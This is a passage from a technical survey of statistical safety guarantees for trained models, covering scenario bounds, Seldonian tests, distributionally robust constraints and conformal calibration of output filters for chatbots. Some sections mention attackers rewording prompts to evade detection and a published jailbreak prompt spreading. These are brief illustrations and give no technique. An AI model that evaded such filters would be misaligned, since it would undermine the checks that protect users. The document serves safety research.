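Paccagnan and Tirlea list deep neural networks, Gaussian processes and control policies among the models that researchers have certified in this way. The property can be anything that the developer can check example by example, such as "gives no harmful answer" rather than "makes no errors".

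This method would be difficult to apply to large language models. Picking examples one at a time takes as many rounds of training as there are picks, and each round requires a test on all the remaining data. That rules out using the method to train a large model from scratch, though it might be feasible for a short round of safety fine-tuning. The selection could also be large. If a model learns to refuse one kind of harmful request only after training on several examples of that kind, then a varied data set will require many picks. k/N alone could then exceed the tolerance, and the developer would find this out only after paying for the training.

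### When the sample is no guide to new situations

Some procedures satisfy every sampled constraint and still fail on new ones, however much data they get. Berger and Jungers ask which procedures avoid this. They call a procedure learnable if, for every ε and δ, some sample size guarantees, for every distribution, a violation rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Two conditions were already known to be sufficient for learning. One is that a limited number of examples always determines the solution. The other is a finite VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of models is. Here it is the size of the largest group of scenarios that the available solutions can split in every possible way into satisfied and violated ones. In classification, a finite VC dimension is also necessary for learning, but Berger and Jungers show that neither condition is necessary for scenario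 procedures. One of their examples, a convex problem with only two decision variables, is learnable by the theorem above although its VC dimension is infinite.

They also found that a learnable procedure cannot shatter groups of scenarios of unlimited size. A procedure shatters a group if, whichever of its scenarios the procedure is given, the solution satisfies those and violates all the others in the group. If a procedure could shatter groups of unlimited size, then for any N there would be a shattered group of 2N scenarios. If these are equally likely and N of them are drawn, the solution violates every scenario that was not drawn. That is at least half of the group, so the violation rate is at least 50%.

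Berger and Jungers apply this to planning a path between two points around a barrier that may stand at any of many angles. One planner computes the shortest path that avoids every barrier in the sample. This path bends just enough to get past each of them, and the planner is unlearnable. A second planner can only choose parabolas. Its answer depends on a single barrier, the one that the best parabola touches, so this planner is learnable. Its paths are longer, but the fact that they avoid the sampled barriers is evidence that they will avoid new ones.

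A developer who patches a chatbot separately for each prompt it failed on is like the first planner. The chatbot may then pass every known test but be no safer on other prompts. A change that affects the chatbot's behaviour broadly is more like a parabola, because a few failures are enough to determine it and it must also work for all the others.

Unlearnability is a worst-case property, so the first planner may still do well if the barrier takes only a few positions. Meeting the necessary condition does not ensure success either. Berger and Jungers construct a procedure that cannot shatter more than two scenarios but can have a violation rate of 50% whatever the sample size. A complete test for learnability remains an open problem, and for a large network, measuring k after training is more practical than trying to prove learnability beforehand.

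### How new the Seldonian limit is

A scenario solution is random because it depends on which scenarios the developer drew, as Calafiore and Campi point out in their 2005 paper. Their main corollary is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sampled problem returns a solution with a violation rate of at most ε. This is the Seldonian constraint with g equal to the violation rate minus ε. Thomas and colleagues present the limit on the procedure as a departure from chance-constrained programming, but the corollary was published twelve years before the Seldonian preprint. In 2014, Margellos and colleagues made the link to machine learning explicit by treating a scenario problem as a learning algorithm, which takes a random sample and returns a hypothesis.

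The safety test also has precedents. Calafiore and Campi recommend checking a finished solution on a new batch of samples and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the result. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) builds such a check into the procedure. The designer solves the problem with fewer scenarios than the theorem requires, tests the solution on fresh ones, and tries again if it fails.

Thomas and colleagues cite the 2005 paper in their preprint. They treat chance constraints as limits on the model rather than on the procedure. This is correct for the classical problem of Charnes and Cooper, in which the planner knows the distribution, but it overlooks that the scenario theorems limit the procedure.

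They also object that variants of chance-constrained programming tend to assume convexity and a restricted class of distributions. The objection about convexity was largely right in 2017. Methods based on the VC dimension existed for non-convex problems, but the VC dimension is hard to determine and often leads to very conservative bounds. The objection about distributions does not apply to the scenario approach, whose guarantee holds for every distribution.

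The paper's best argument is that the older methods could not express the constraint in its own example, a limit on the difference between two groups' average prediction errors. A scenario is a single situation in which a model either behaves acceptably or does not. No single job applicant can violate a limit on a difference between averages, so the limit cannot be enforced by sampling scenarios and imposing a constraint for each. The limit is convex for a linear predictor, so convexity is not the obstacle.

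One could treat a batch of 1,000 applicants as one scenario and require the measured disparity in each batch to be small. The theorem would then limit the share of future batches with a large measured disparity. That share depends on the batch size and differs from the true disparity. This approach would also take thousands of batches. A Seldonian test estimates the two averages directly, so it can handle limits on quantities that aren't violation rates, such as fairness limits, average costs and changes in the rate of low blood sugar.

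Learning theorists had used this form of guarantee even before the scenario approach. Thomas and colleagues added a wider range of measures, which the user can choose without knowing the distribution, and the option of returning No Solution Found when the data do not support a guarantee. These additions matter for language models because a developer may want to limit an average cost, and nobody can promise in advance that training will succeed.

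A developer could also combine the two approaches by running Pick-to-Learn, computing the bound from k, and returning the model only if the bound is at or below the tolerance. By the same argument as for the safety test, this would be a Seldonian algorithm for limits on the violation rate. Its guarantee would be exact, and the developer would not need to split the data into candidate and safety sets.

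Like both of its parents, such an algorithm would still depend on new situations coming from the same distribution as the sample.

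## Guarantees that hold for a whole set of distributions

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes two ways its guarantee can weaken once a model is in use. Harmful prompts that were rare during training may become common, and users may reword their requests to evade detection. The paper leaves both problems to future work.

Operations researchers deal with such changes by requiring the limit to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set:

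Pr over W from P ( θ misbehaves in W ) ≤ ε for every P in the set

A distributionally robust chance constraint limits the probability of an unsafe outcome under every distribution in a set. The idea goes back to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how many newspapers a vendor should order without knowing the distribution of demand. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) say the set should be large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude bizarre distributions that would make every decision too cautious.

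### Knowing only the mean and variance

Suppose a planner knows the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a model's scores, but not the shape of their distribution. As before, a score above zero means that the model misbehaves. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a score is at least k standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to ε gives the constraint

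μ(θ) + √( (1 − ε)/ε ) × σ(θ) ≤ 0

The same factor appears in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of chance-constrained methods. When ε is 5%, the factor is √19, or 4.36, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution. A model with an average score of −1 therefore passes only if its standard deviation is at most 0.23, instead of 0.61. The gap widens as ε shrinks. At 1% the factor is 9.95, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution, and at 0.1% it is 31.6, compared with 3.09.

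The planner needs this much caution if the distribution could have any shape. A model that only just satisfies the normal constraint has a violation rate of 5% if its scores are normal, but the rate could be as high as 27% under a different distribution with the same mean and variance. In the distribution that makes the 4.36 necessary, 95% of situations score slightly below the mean and the other 5% score 4.36 standard deviations above it. A chatbot that handles nearly every request well but fails badly on one kind would have scores similar to these. Where such a pattern is implausible, planners can shrink the set, for example by allowing only distributions with a single peak.

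Jiang and Guan (2013) note in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* that, for a single constraint of this kind, the CVaR limit and the chance constraint are equivalent when both must hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance. A planner who knows only the mean and variance can therefore use the easier CVaR constraint without losing any performance.

Collecting more data does little to reduce the multiplier. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) points out that these sets do not shrink to the true distribution as the sample grows. Even a planner who knew the mean and variance exactly would need a multiplier of 4.36. In practice the planner has to estimate both and add a further margin for estimation error. *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) addresses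 this estimation problem.

### Changes in how common each situation is

Another kind of set, called a ball, contains every distribution within a given distance, the radius, of an estimated distribution. Jiang and Guan measure this distance with divergences, which compare how probable each situation is under the two distributions. They proved that, under mild conditions, the robust constraint is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under the estimated distribution with a lower tolerance, ε′. A developer can therefore use existing methods after replacing ε with ε′.

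The simplest case is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one event. Misbehaviour by the model is an event, so if the radius is r, the violation rate can rise by at most r, and ε′ is ε − r. If r equals ε, the model can pass only if its probability of misbehaving under the estimated distribution is zero, and if r is larger, it can pass only if it would not misbehave in any possible situation.

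For two other common divergences, the radius d and the lowered tolerance are related by

χ²: d = (ε − ε′)² / ( ε′ (1 − ε′) )

Kullback-Leibler: d = ε ln( ε/ε′ ) + (1 − ε) ln( (1 − ε)/(1 − ε′) )

A developer could also limit the ratio of each situation's new probability to its old one. If no situation becomes more than ten times as common, the violation rate rises at most tenfold. The table gives the highest violation rate a model can have under the estimated distribution for its worst-case rate to stay within 5%.

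| Limit on the change | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 1% or 4% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| χ² divergence of 0.01 or 0.1 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01 or 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| No situation more than 2 or 10 times as common | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The rows show that small radii can use up much of the tolerance, but not which measure is the most cautious, because the radii are in different units. A tenfold limit also requires more testing. To support a tolerance of 1%, the developer has to show that the rate is at most 0.1% under the tested distribution. With 95% confidence, that takes 2,995 test situations without a violation, instead of the 299 needed to show a rate of at most 1%.

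Under the tenfold limit, the distribution with the highest average cost makes the worst tenth of situations ten times as common and drops all the others. Its average cost is therefore the average over the worst tenth, which is the CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues object that limits on average cost ignore uncertainty about the distribution. When they trained a language model with CVaR weights, they were in effect also guarding against the worst cases becoming more common.

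Divergence balls are much less help against unseen prompts. The distributions in a Kullback-Leibler ball centred on a sample can give the sampled situations different probabilities, but cannot include new situations. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that such a ball contains the true distribution with probability zero if that distribution is continuous. Jiang and Guan avoid this by sorting the situations into bins or smoothing the estimated distribution. A developer could sort prompts by topic, but would then have to assume that a new prompt resembles the tested ones in its bin.

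### Changes in the situations themselves

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total effort needed to turn one into the other, where moving a probability p over a distance x takes p × x effort. A Wasserstein ball around a sample therefore contains distributions with new situations that differ slightly from the sampled ones, such as reworded prompts.

Chen and colleagues describe the worst distribution in such a ball. For each of the N sampled situations, find the distance to the nearest situation in which the model would misbehave. This distance is zero if the model already misbehaves. An imagined adversary with a total budget of N times the radius, ρ, then moves the sampled situations to those failures, starting with the nearest, until the budget runs out. The model satisfies the robust constraint if

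sum of the εN smallest distances ≥ ρN

Suppose two chatbots each fail on ten of 1,000 test prompts, and the Wasserstein radius is 0.002, so an adversary can move the prompts a total distance of 2. For the first chatbot, the passing prompts closest to a failure are each 0.1 away from one. The adversary can move 20 of them, which raises the worst-case violation rate to 3%. For the second, they are each 0.5 away, so the adversary can move only four, and the worst-case rate is 1.4%. A total variation ball would give both chatbots the same worst-case rate, but the Wasserstein ball gives a lower rate to the one that is harder to push into misbehaving.

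This approach is attractive for language models but difficult to compute. Someone has to define a distance that puts a prompt close to its rewordings, and then find the nearest rewording that makes the model fail. If the search misses a closer failure, the calculation understates the risk. Chen and colleagues solve the problem exactly for safety conditions that are linear inequalities, but conditions on a neural network's behaviour don't have that form.

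One way to avoid the search is to limit how quickly a model's loss can change as its input changes. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a bound of the form

average loss after the shift ≤ average loss before + L × ρ

where L is the largest change in loss per unit of distance. It assumes that only the inputs change, while the right answer to each stays the same. A yes/no count of violations has no finite L because it jumps, but the ramp that Nemirovski and Shapiro put in its place has a slope of at most 1/t. If the model's score changes by at most K per unit of distance, the violation rate anywhere in the ball is at most the average of the ramp plus Kρ/t. For large networks, the values of K that anyone can prove are usually too high for this to be useful.

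The scenario approach can also cover small changes in the distribution. The Prohorov distance between two distributions is at most r if one can pair draws from them so that paired draws are more than r apart with probability at most r. A developer can draw scenarios from the estimated distribution and require acceptable behaviour in every situation within r of each scenario. For a convex problem, the scenario theorem then bounds the chance that a new draw from the estimated distribution lies within r of a failure. Adding r to that bound limits the violation rate for every distribution within Prohorov distance r of the estimated one.

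### Ambiguity sets calibrated from data

An ambiguity set built from data can also limit the probability that a training procedure returns an unsafe model. If the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, then with at least that probability, every model that satisfies the robust constraint has a true violation rate of at most ε. A procedure that returns only models satisfying the constraint therefore has a failure probability of at most δ. Because the same ambiguity set covers every model, the procedure can search through any number of them and does not need a held-out safety set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this argument for average loss, where the highest average loss over a ball of distributions is an upper confidence bound on the true average loss.

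Guaranteeing a result for every model at once takes more data than testing one model. Jiang and Guan give an approximate formula for the radius of a divergence ball when the data fall into bins. With 2,000 observations in 30 bins and 95% confidence, the Kullback-Leibler radius is about 0.011, which lowers a tolerance of 5% to 2.4%. With 20,000 observations, the tolerance falls only to 4.1%.

For Wasserstein balls the cost depends on k, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. *Feasibility Analysis and Regularity Characterization of Distributionally Robust Safe Stabilizing Controllers* (2023) gives the radius for large samples as

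ρ = ( ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂ N) )^( 1/max(k, 2) )

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the distribution. Halving the radius takes four times as much data in two dimensions, 1,024 times as much in ten and about 10³⁰ times as much in a hundred. Language models represent text with vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, halves with four times the data in any number of dimensions, so a held-out test is a far cheaper protection against sampling error. A smaller ball may work well in practice, since the bound for one particular model can hold even if the ball misses the true distribution, but the formula does not prove that it will.

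Calibrated sets can nevertheless improve decisions. Jiang and Guan tested them on portfolios of four randomly chosen assets, repeating the experiment 100 times with prices from 2008 to 2011. Compared with maximising the average past return, a Kullback-Leibler ball gave 13% more final wealth on average, with less than half the standard deviation. A set based on means and variances gave only 2% more wealth but had the smallest standard deviation, and it did best during the market slump of 2008 and 2009. The comparison between the two sets is not entirely fair, because Jiang and Guan used a conservative approximation for the second.

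### Fairness when the population changes

To cover an ambiguity set, a Seldonian safety test only has to bound the highest value of g over the set, rather than g for the sampled distribution. The proof is the same. If the constraint limits the violation rate and the set has total variation radius r, the test adds r to the upper confidence bound. A model with no violations in 1,000 trials has a Hoeffding bound of 3.9%, so with a tolerance of 5% it passes the safety test if r is 1% and fails if r is 2%.

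*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to populations in which some groups become more or less common. Its method, Shifty, does not need data from the new population. Instead, the user supplies either each group's exact share of that population or a range for it (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). Shifty splits the data in the usual Seldonian way, but its safety test bounds the candidate's unfairness in the new population.

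If the user knows the new shares, the test can weight each person by their group's new share divided by its old share, just as importance weighting adjusted the insulin records. If the user knows only a range for each share, the test has to find the worst combination of shares within those ranges.

Suppose a lending model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified younger women, 30% of qualified older women and 15% of qualified men of any age. If half of the qualified women are older, the model rejects 20% of qualified women overall, a gap of 5 percentage points between women and men. If the older share of qualified women could rise to 80%, the rate for women could reach 26% and the gap could reach 11 points. If the limit on the gap were 10 points, the model would satisfy the ordinary constraint but not the robust one. A change in the ratio of women to men would not affect the gap, because each rate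 concerns only one sex. The user therefore has to consider changes in other characteristics, such as age.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census data and on records of university entrance exams and students' later success. The models it returned avoided unfair behaviour after the population changed, while models from existing methods did not.

This ambiguity set is much smaller than a divergence ball, because only the groups' shares can change and the people within each group must stay the same on average. Users can often justify it with outside evidence. For example, a university opening a campus in another region can look up the ages and incomes of the people who live there. But if older applicants in the new region differ from those in the data, the guarantee fails, and the university can't detect this from the shares.

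### Ambiguity sets in language model training

Researchers have used ambiguity sets to train language models since at least 2025, but mostly to prepare the models for changes in people's preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between answers without first fitting a reward model. Its two algorithms performed well when test preferences differed from those in training.

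*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) compares Wasserstein, Kullback-Leibler and χ² sets for the same purpose. The χ² version was the most consistent. The paper also proves that, for the Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler sets, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the amount of data. This is the same rate as without robustness, provided that the training data cover the relevant answers well enough. That condition is hard to meet for the rare harmful answers that matter most for safety.

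A training method can improve performance after a distribution shift without guaranteeing safety. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses divergence balls around the distribution of short stretches of text in the training data. The method improved two eight-billion-parameter models' results on most of the mathematics and coding tests that differed from the training data. The paper lists the lack of formal guarantees against worst-case safety failures among its limitations.

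*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a safety constraint by testing a robust learning algorithm on Safe RLHF's training problem. However, the constraint still limits an average rather than a violation rate, and the test uses Pythia-70m, a language model with only 70 million parameters.

A developer can also certify the model again after every change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of a model that judges whether another model's answers are safe. The bound holds with a stated probability over the test sample, but only while the answering model, its system prompt and the distribution of users' prompts stay the same. The sample may include adversarial prompts, but if the mix of prompts changes, the developer has to recompute the bound. This approach avoids guessing a radius, but leaves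 users without a guarantee between the change and the new certificate.

As of late 2026, no published work appears to limit the probability that training returns a language model whose rate of harmful answers is too high for some distribution in an ambiguity set. A developer could adapt HC-RLHF's safety test to bound a violation rate instead of an average cost, then add r to the bound for total variation or multiply it by ten for a limit on ratios. The mathematics is simple, but the choice of r or ten would be difficult to defend.

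### Who can justify the radius

A developer can use statistical theory to calculate how large a set must be to allow for sampling error, because that error depends on the sample's size and how it was drawn, but not to predict how much the world will change afterwards. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* allows the set's radius to be either prescribed or computed from data as an upper confidence bound. Computing the bound requires a sample from the new distribution, which a developer could get from users' recent prompts. Measuring how far the prompts had moved would not require judging any answers, but it would cover only changes that had already happened.

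Past shifts can help a developer choose the radius. If the developer has measured 24 monthly shifts and the next one comes from the same process, the chance that it will exceed all of them is at most 1 in 25. A radius equal to the largest past shift would then be large enough with probability at least 96%. But this assumes that the process will stay the same, which is the kind of assumption the ambiguity set was meant to remove, and it fails if attackers discover a new technique.

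The shape of the set matters as much as its size. Suppose someone publishes a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safety training, and its share of all requests rises from one in ten million to one in a thousand. That is a 10,000-fold increase, far outside a set that allows each prompt to become at most ten times as common, but the total variation distance is only about 0.1%. If the same chatbot launches in a country with another language, the total variation distance between old and new prompts could be close to 100%, while a Wasserstein distance that puts translations close together might be small. No single radius protects against both changes unless it is so large that almost no model would pass.

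Jiang and Guan suggest that planners can choose the radius to reflect how much risk they are willing to take. That is reasonable for an investor who bears the losses. When a developer chooses the radius and other people bear the harm, a small radius makes the guarantee easier to obtain without making anyone safer.

Reporting the largest radius at which the model still passes would be more informative. For total variation, this radius is ε minus the upper confidence bound, so a model with a tolerance ε of 5% and a bound of 3.9% can withstand a shift of 1.1 percentage points. In the worst case, 1.1% of all requests would be new ones on which the model always fails. People who know the users can judge whether that is likely, and the developer can watch for unfamiliar requests once the model is in use.

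## Controlling average harm in use instead

A developer can also leave a trained model unchanged and adjust how its outputs are handled, for example by blocking the riskiest answers. The developer then guarantees a limit on the expected harm in the next case, rather than on the probability that training returns an unsafe model. This expected harm is an average over both the next case and the calibration data, which are the past cases used to adjust the system. The guarantee usually takes less data to support, and a developer can make it about a model that someone else trained.

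### Setting a threshold from past cases

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for keeping this average at or below a chosen level, α. The system needs one adjustable setting, λ, for which higher values are safer. For each of n past cases, the developer works out the loss, Lᵢ(λ), which measures the harm at each setting and never exceeds a known maximum, B. The developer then chooses the lowest λ for which

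( L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α

B stands in for the loss in the next case, which nobody knows yet. If no setting satisfies the inequality, the developer uses the safest one, which must keep the loss within α in every case. For a chatbot, refusing every request would usually meet this requirement.

The proof starts with a hypothetical developer who already knows the next case and picks the lowest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is also at most α. The real rule uses B in place of the next case's true loss, which can only raise the average, so the resulting setting is at least as safe.

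This argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not when a prompt from an attacker who has studied the filter is added to a sample of last year's prompts.

For the chatbot filter described earlier, let the loss be 1 if a harmful answer gets through and 0 if the filter blocks it. If the filter blocks all n sampled harmful answers, the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1), so 99 answers are enough to keep the average loss to at most 1%. The scenario approach needed 299 answers for 95% confidence that the rate was at most 1%. With 299 answers, conformal risk control would allow a filter that lets two of them through and so blocks fewer harmless answers.

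Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on software that marks polyps in medical images, allowing it to miss 10% of polyp pixels on average. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the rates were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits had a miss rate above 10%, although some of that spread comes from measuring on only 781 images. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average over splits.

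### When a stricter setting can do more harm

The rule can fail badly if the loss sometimes rises as the setting gets stricter. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains three claims, and the system deletes those with confidence scores below a threshold. The claim with the highest score is false and the other two are true. A low threshold keeps all three, so a third of the remaining claims are false. Raising the threshold until only the highest-scoring claim is left increases that share to 100%.

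One remedy is to replace each case's loss with its highest value at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can be very cautious, because cases have their worst losses at different settings. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that applying the same correction to the average loss gives a lower curve.

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, uses the second kind of correction. The developer starts at the safest setting and relaxes it until the average, including B, first exceeds α. The expected loss is then at most α plus a term that depends on how far the chosen setting moves when one calibration case changes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also bases its guarantee on this stability. It shows that the original rule needs no extra term when stricter settings never do more harm.

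### A cap on departures from a trusted policy

Some harms can't be controlled by adjusting a threshold. For example, no filter setting changes whether a laboratory can make a proposed protein. Prinster and colleagues therefore adjust how often a system takes each action.

They begin with a reference policy that the developer trusts to keep the average loss within α, such as the version already in use. The developer records a sample of its actions and their losses, sets some of the records aside for calibration, and trains a new policy by any method. The system then uses a compromise between the two policies, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

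min( probability under the new policy, β × probability under the reference policy )

where β is the cap. A low β gives almost the reference policy, and a high one gives the new policy.

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 1% of its cautious answers and 10% of its bold ones. The reference policy answers boldly in 10% of cases and the new policy in 80%.

| Cap, β | Share of bold answers | Average rate of rule-breaking |
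|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.0% |
| 1.6 | 44% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 8.2% |

If α is 5%, the best cap is 1.6. Bold answers are then 4.4 times as common as under the reference policy, not 1.6 times, because the capped probabilities have to be scaled up to total 100%.

A real developer doesn't know the rates in the last column and has to calibrate the cap. They estimate the average loss at each β by importance weighting the reference policy's records, as in the insulin experiment. The estimate also includes one imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. They raise β from its lowest value and keep the last value before the estimate exceeds α. With 1,000 records and a β of 1.6, the imaginary case adds about 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, so the developer would have to choose a slightly lower cap.

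In use, the system applies the cap by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β × probability under the reference policy / probability under the new policy )

If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, it accepts every cautious answer and one in five bold ones, which takes 2.8 draws per answer on average. The developer can change α later without retraining either model. However, the developer must be able to compute an action's probability under both models, which could rule out a commercial model whose provider doesn't reveal probabilities, unless the developer can estimate them.

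Prinster and colleagues prove that

average loss ≤ α + max( α, B − α ) × s

where s is the average relative change in β when one calibration record changes. If α is 5%, B is 1 and s is 1%, the bound is about 6%. The promise is therefore slightly weaker than "at most α", by an amount that the developer has to estimate. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation when the records come from several rounds of training, so the experiments approximate them.

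### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the corrected threshold rule, without the cap, on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, which GPT-4o had divided into separate claims. The rule deletes doubtful claims to keep the share of false ones among the rest below a target. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 targets from 0.5% to 10% and averaged the results over 25 random splits. The average share of false claims was at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as either alternative, often many more. These results show that the method worked in this test more than they confirm the theorem, which assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold. The loss here is the share of false claims, which jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim.

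In the second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, covering robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues labelled some unusual records as off limits and allowed the program to choose them up to 20% of the time. The cap kept violations at that level while the program's predictions improved, in some cases becoming more accurate than without a cap.

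For the third, they trained a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols, a simplified version of protein design in which some sequences are impossible to make. The share of impossible sequences soon rose above 80% without a cap, but with a cap they could control it by changing α. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

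Tolerances of 20% and 60% are far higher than anyone would accept for serious harm. Long answers from a chatbot would also be harder to handle. If a new model makes each of an answer's 500 tokens (words or parts of words) 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as likely. A few records could then dominate the weighted average, and the calibration would probably keep the system close to the reference policy.

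### One bad deployment in twenty

Prinster and colleagues describe a trade-off between their guarantee, which limits average harm, and the Seldonian guarantee, which holds with high probability. The Seldonian guarantee is more conservative but protects against an unlucky calibration sample, while theirs leaves more room for performance but allows some deployments to exceed the limit.

Suppose many companies each calibrate the chatbot filter on their own 99 harmful answers. Averaged across the companies, 1% of new harmful answers get through. But the rate is above 1% at about 37% of the companies, and above 3% at about one in twenty.

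An average misbehavior rate of 1% could include deployments with much higher rates. If 19 deployments never misbehave and the twentieth misbehaves in 20% of cases, the average is still 1%. By Markov's inequality, an average of 1% means that at most one deployment in twenty can have a rate of 20% or more.

Neither guarantee is a good substitute for the other. To get 95% confidence in a 1% limit by applying Markov's inequality to a limit on the average, a developer would have to set α at 0.05%, which takes 1,999 harmful answers without a miss instead of 299. Conversely, 95% confidence in a 1% limit allows an average as high as 5.95%, as calculated earlier.

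The average is a reasonable target for a company that calibrates separately for hundreds of clients and cares about total harm. A developer who serves a million people after calibrating once depends on that single calibration, and if it turns out badly, there are no other deployments to offset the harm. Prinster and colleagues also note that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions than about a whole population, and that developers may need to recalibrate if the mix of requests changes.

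They think the greatest difference is that their method can regulate a model trained by someone else, making it safe enough to use, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only certify its own solution. But the Seldonian proof allows any candidate, including a capped version of another company's model. A developer could choose β on one part of the data and run a safety test on the rest. This would take more data and might return No Solution Found, but it would combine regulation with a high-probability guarantee.

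### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (2021) also adjusts a finished model, but offers a high-probability guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the method works however well or badly the original model fits the data.

The developer lists candidate settings in advance. For each one, they test the hypothesis that its average loss is above the limit, and keep the setting only if the calibration data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. They then use the best-performing setting that remains. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, every setting they kept has an average loss within the limit. This guarantee has the same form as a limit on the probability that training returns an unsafe model, except that the procedure here only chooses a setting.

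The simplest way to allow for many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among them, as in the insulin experiment. With 100 possible filter thresholds and a δ of 5%, each test is allowed an error probability of 0.05%, and the filter must catch 757 harmful answers without a miss for a threshold to pass. The developer can use fewer answers by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from safest to least safe, and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can then be accepted only if the first unsafe one passes its test, so each test can use the full 5% and needs only 299 answers.

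In the medical experiment, Learn then Test was one of the two alternatives that kept fewer true claims. Prinster and colleagues attribute this to the conservative inequalities behind its high-probability guarantee.

### Several filters at once

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal risk control to a series of filters. Each filter scores an answer and intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold. The method sets the thresholds one at a time, keeping the average loss from each filter's interventions within a set limit.

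They tested MultiRisk on a seven-billion-parameter language model, using ten random splits with 500 calibration cases and 500 test cases each. Two filters scored answers for different kinds of harm, and a third measured the model's uncertainty. If any filter flagged an answer, the system replaced it with a short refusal. MultiRisk kept all three average costs close to their budgets. Its objective cost, which measured how unhelpful the passing answers were, was lower than that of three versions of Learn then Test with the Bonferroni correction.

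Two of the filters screen for harm, but the budgets limit the loss from refusing, which Joshi and colleagues measured by how unhelpful the refusals were. The guarantee does not limit the share of harmful answers that get through. A developer who wanted that limit would have to define the loss differently.

The comparison also favours the average guarantee. To put the methods on the same footing, Joshi and colleagues assumed that whenever Learn then Test's guarantee fails, the cost is as high as possible:

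average budget = (1 − δ) × Learn then Test budget + δ × maximum cost

If the average budget is 10% of the maximum harm and δ is 5%, Learn then Test must use a budget of 5.3%. If δ is 10%, its budget is zero. The result shows that Learn then Test is an inefficient way to control an average. But a developer worried about an unlucky calibration sample would need to know how often each method chooses a threshold whose average harm exceeds the same budget.

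In a separate simulation, Joshi and colleagues showed why the worst-case term in the conformal rule matters. They drew 5,000 calibration sets of only 20 cases each, in which one of the costs was usually at most 1 but reached 90 in 1% of cases. Without the worst-case term, MultiRisk had an average cost of 0.67, against a budget of 0.23, because about 82% of the calibration sets contained no case with a cost of 90. With the term included, the method always chose the safest threshold and the cost was zero, because the term alone was 90/21, or about 4.3, far over the budget. With the 500 calibration cases of the language model experiment, the two versions behaved almost identically.

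## What the stated probability says about the model in hand

If a developer trains one model and it passes a safety test with δ at 5%, the limit on the procedure does not show that this model has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe. The 5% is a share of all the runs the developer might have had, including those that end in No Solution Found, which count as successes. The developer wants to know about the runs that return a model, which may be a small minority.

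### Unsafe models among those returned

Suppose 90% of the candidates a procedure proposes are unsafe, and that unsafe candidates pass the safety test 5% of the time and safe ones 80% of the time.

| In 1,000 runs | Candidates | Models returned |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 45 |
| Safe | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 |

The procedure returns an unsafe model in 4.5% of runs, which is within the limit. But it returns only 125 models, and 45 of them, or 36%, are unsafe.

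The share of returned models that are unsafe depends on the share of candidates that were unsafe to begin with (the base rate). With the same test, 0.7% of returned models are unsafe if the base rate is 10%, 6% if it is 50%, and 86% if it is 99%. If every candidate is unsafe, every returned model is too, but the procedure meets its limit because it returns a model in only 5% of runs.

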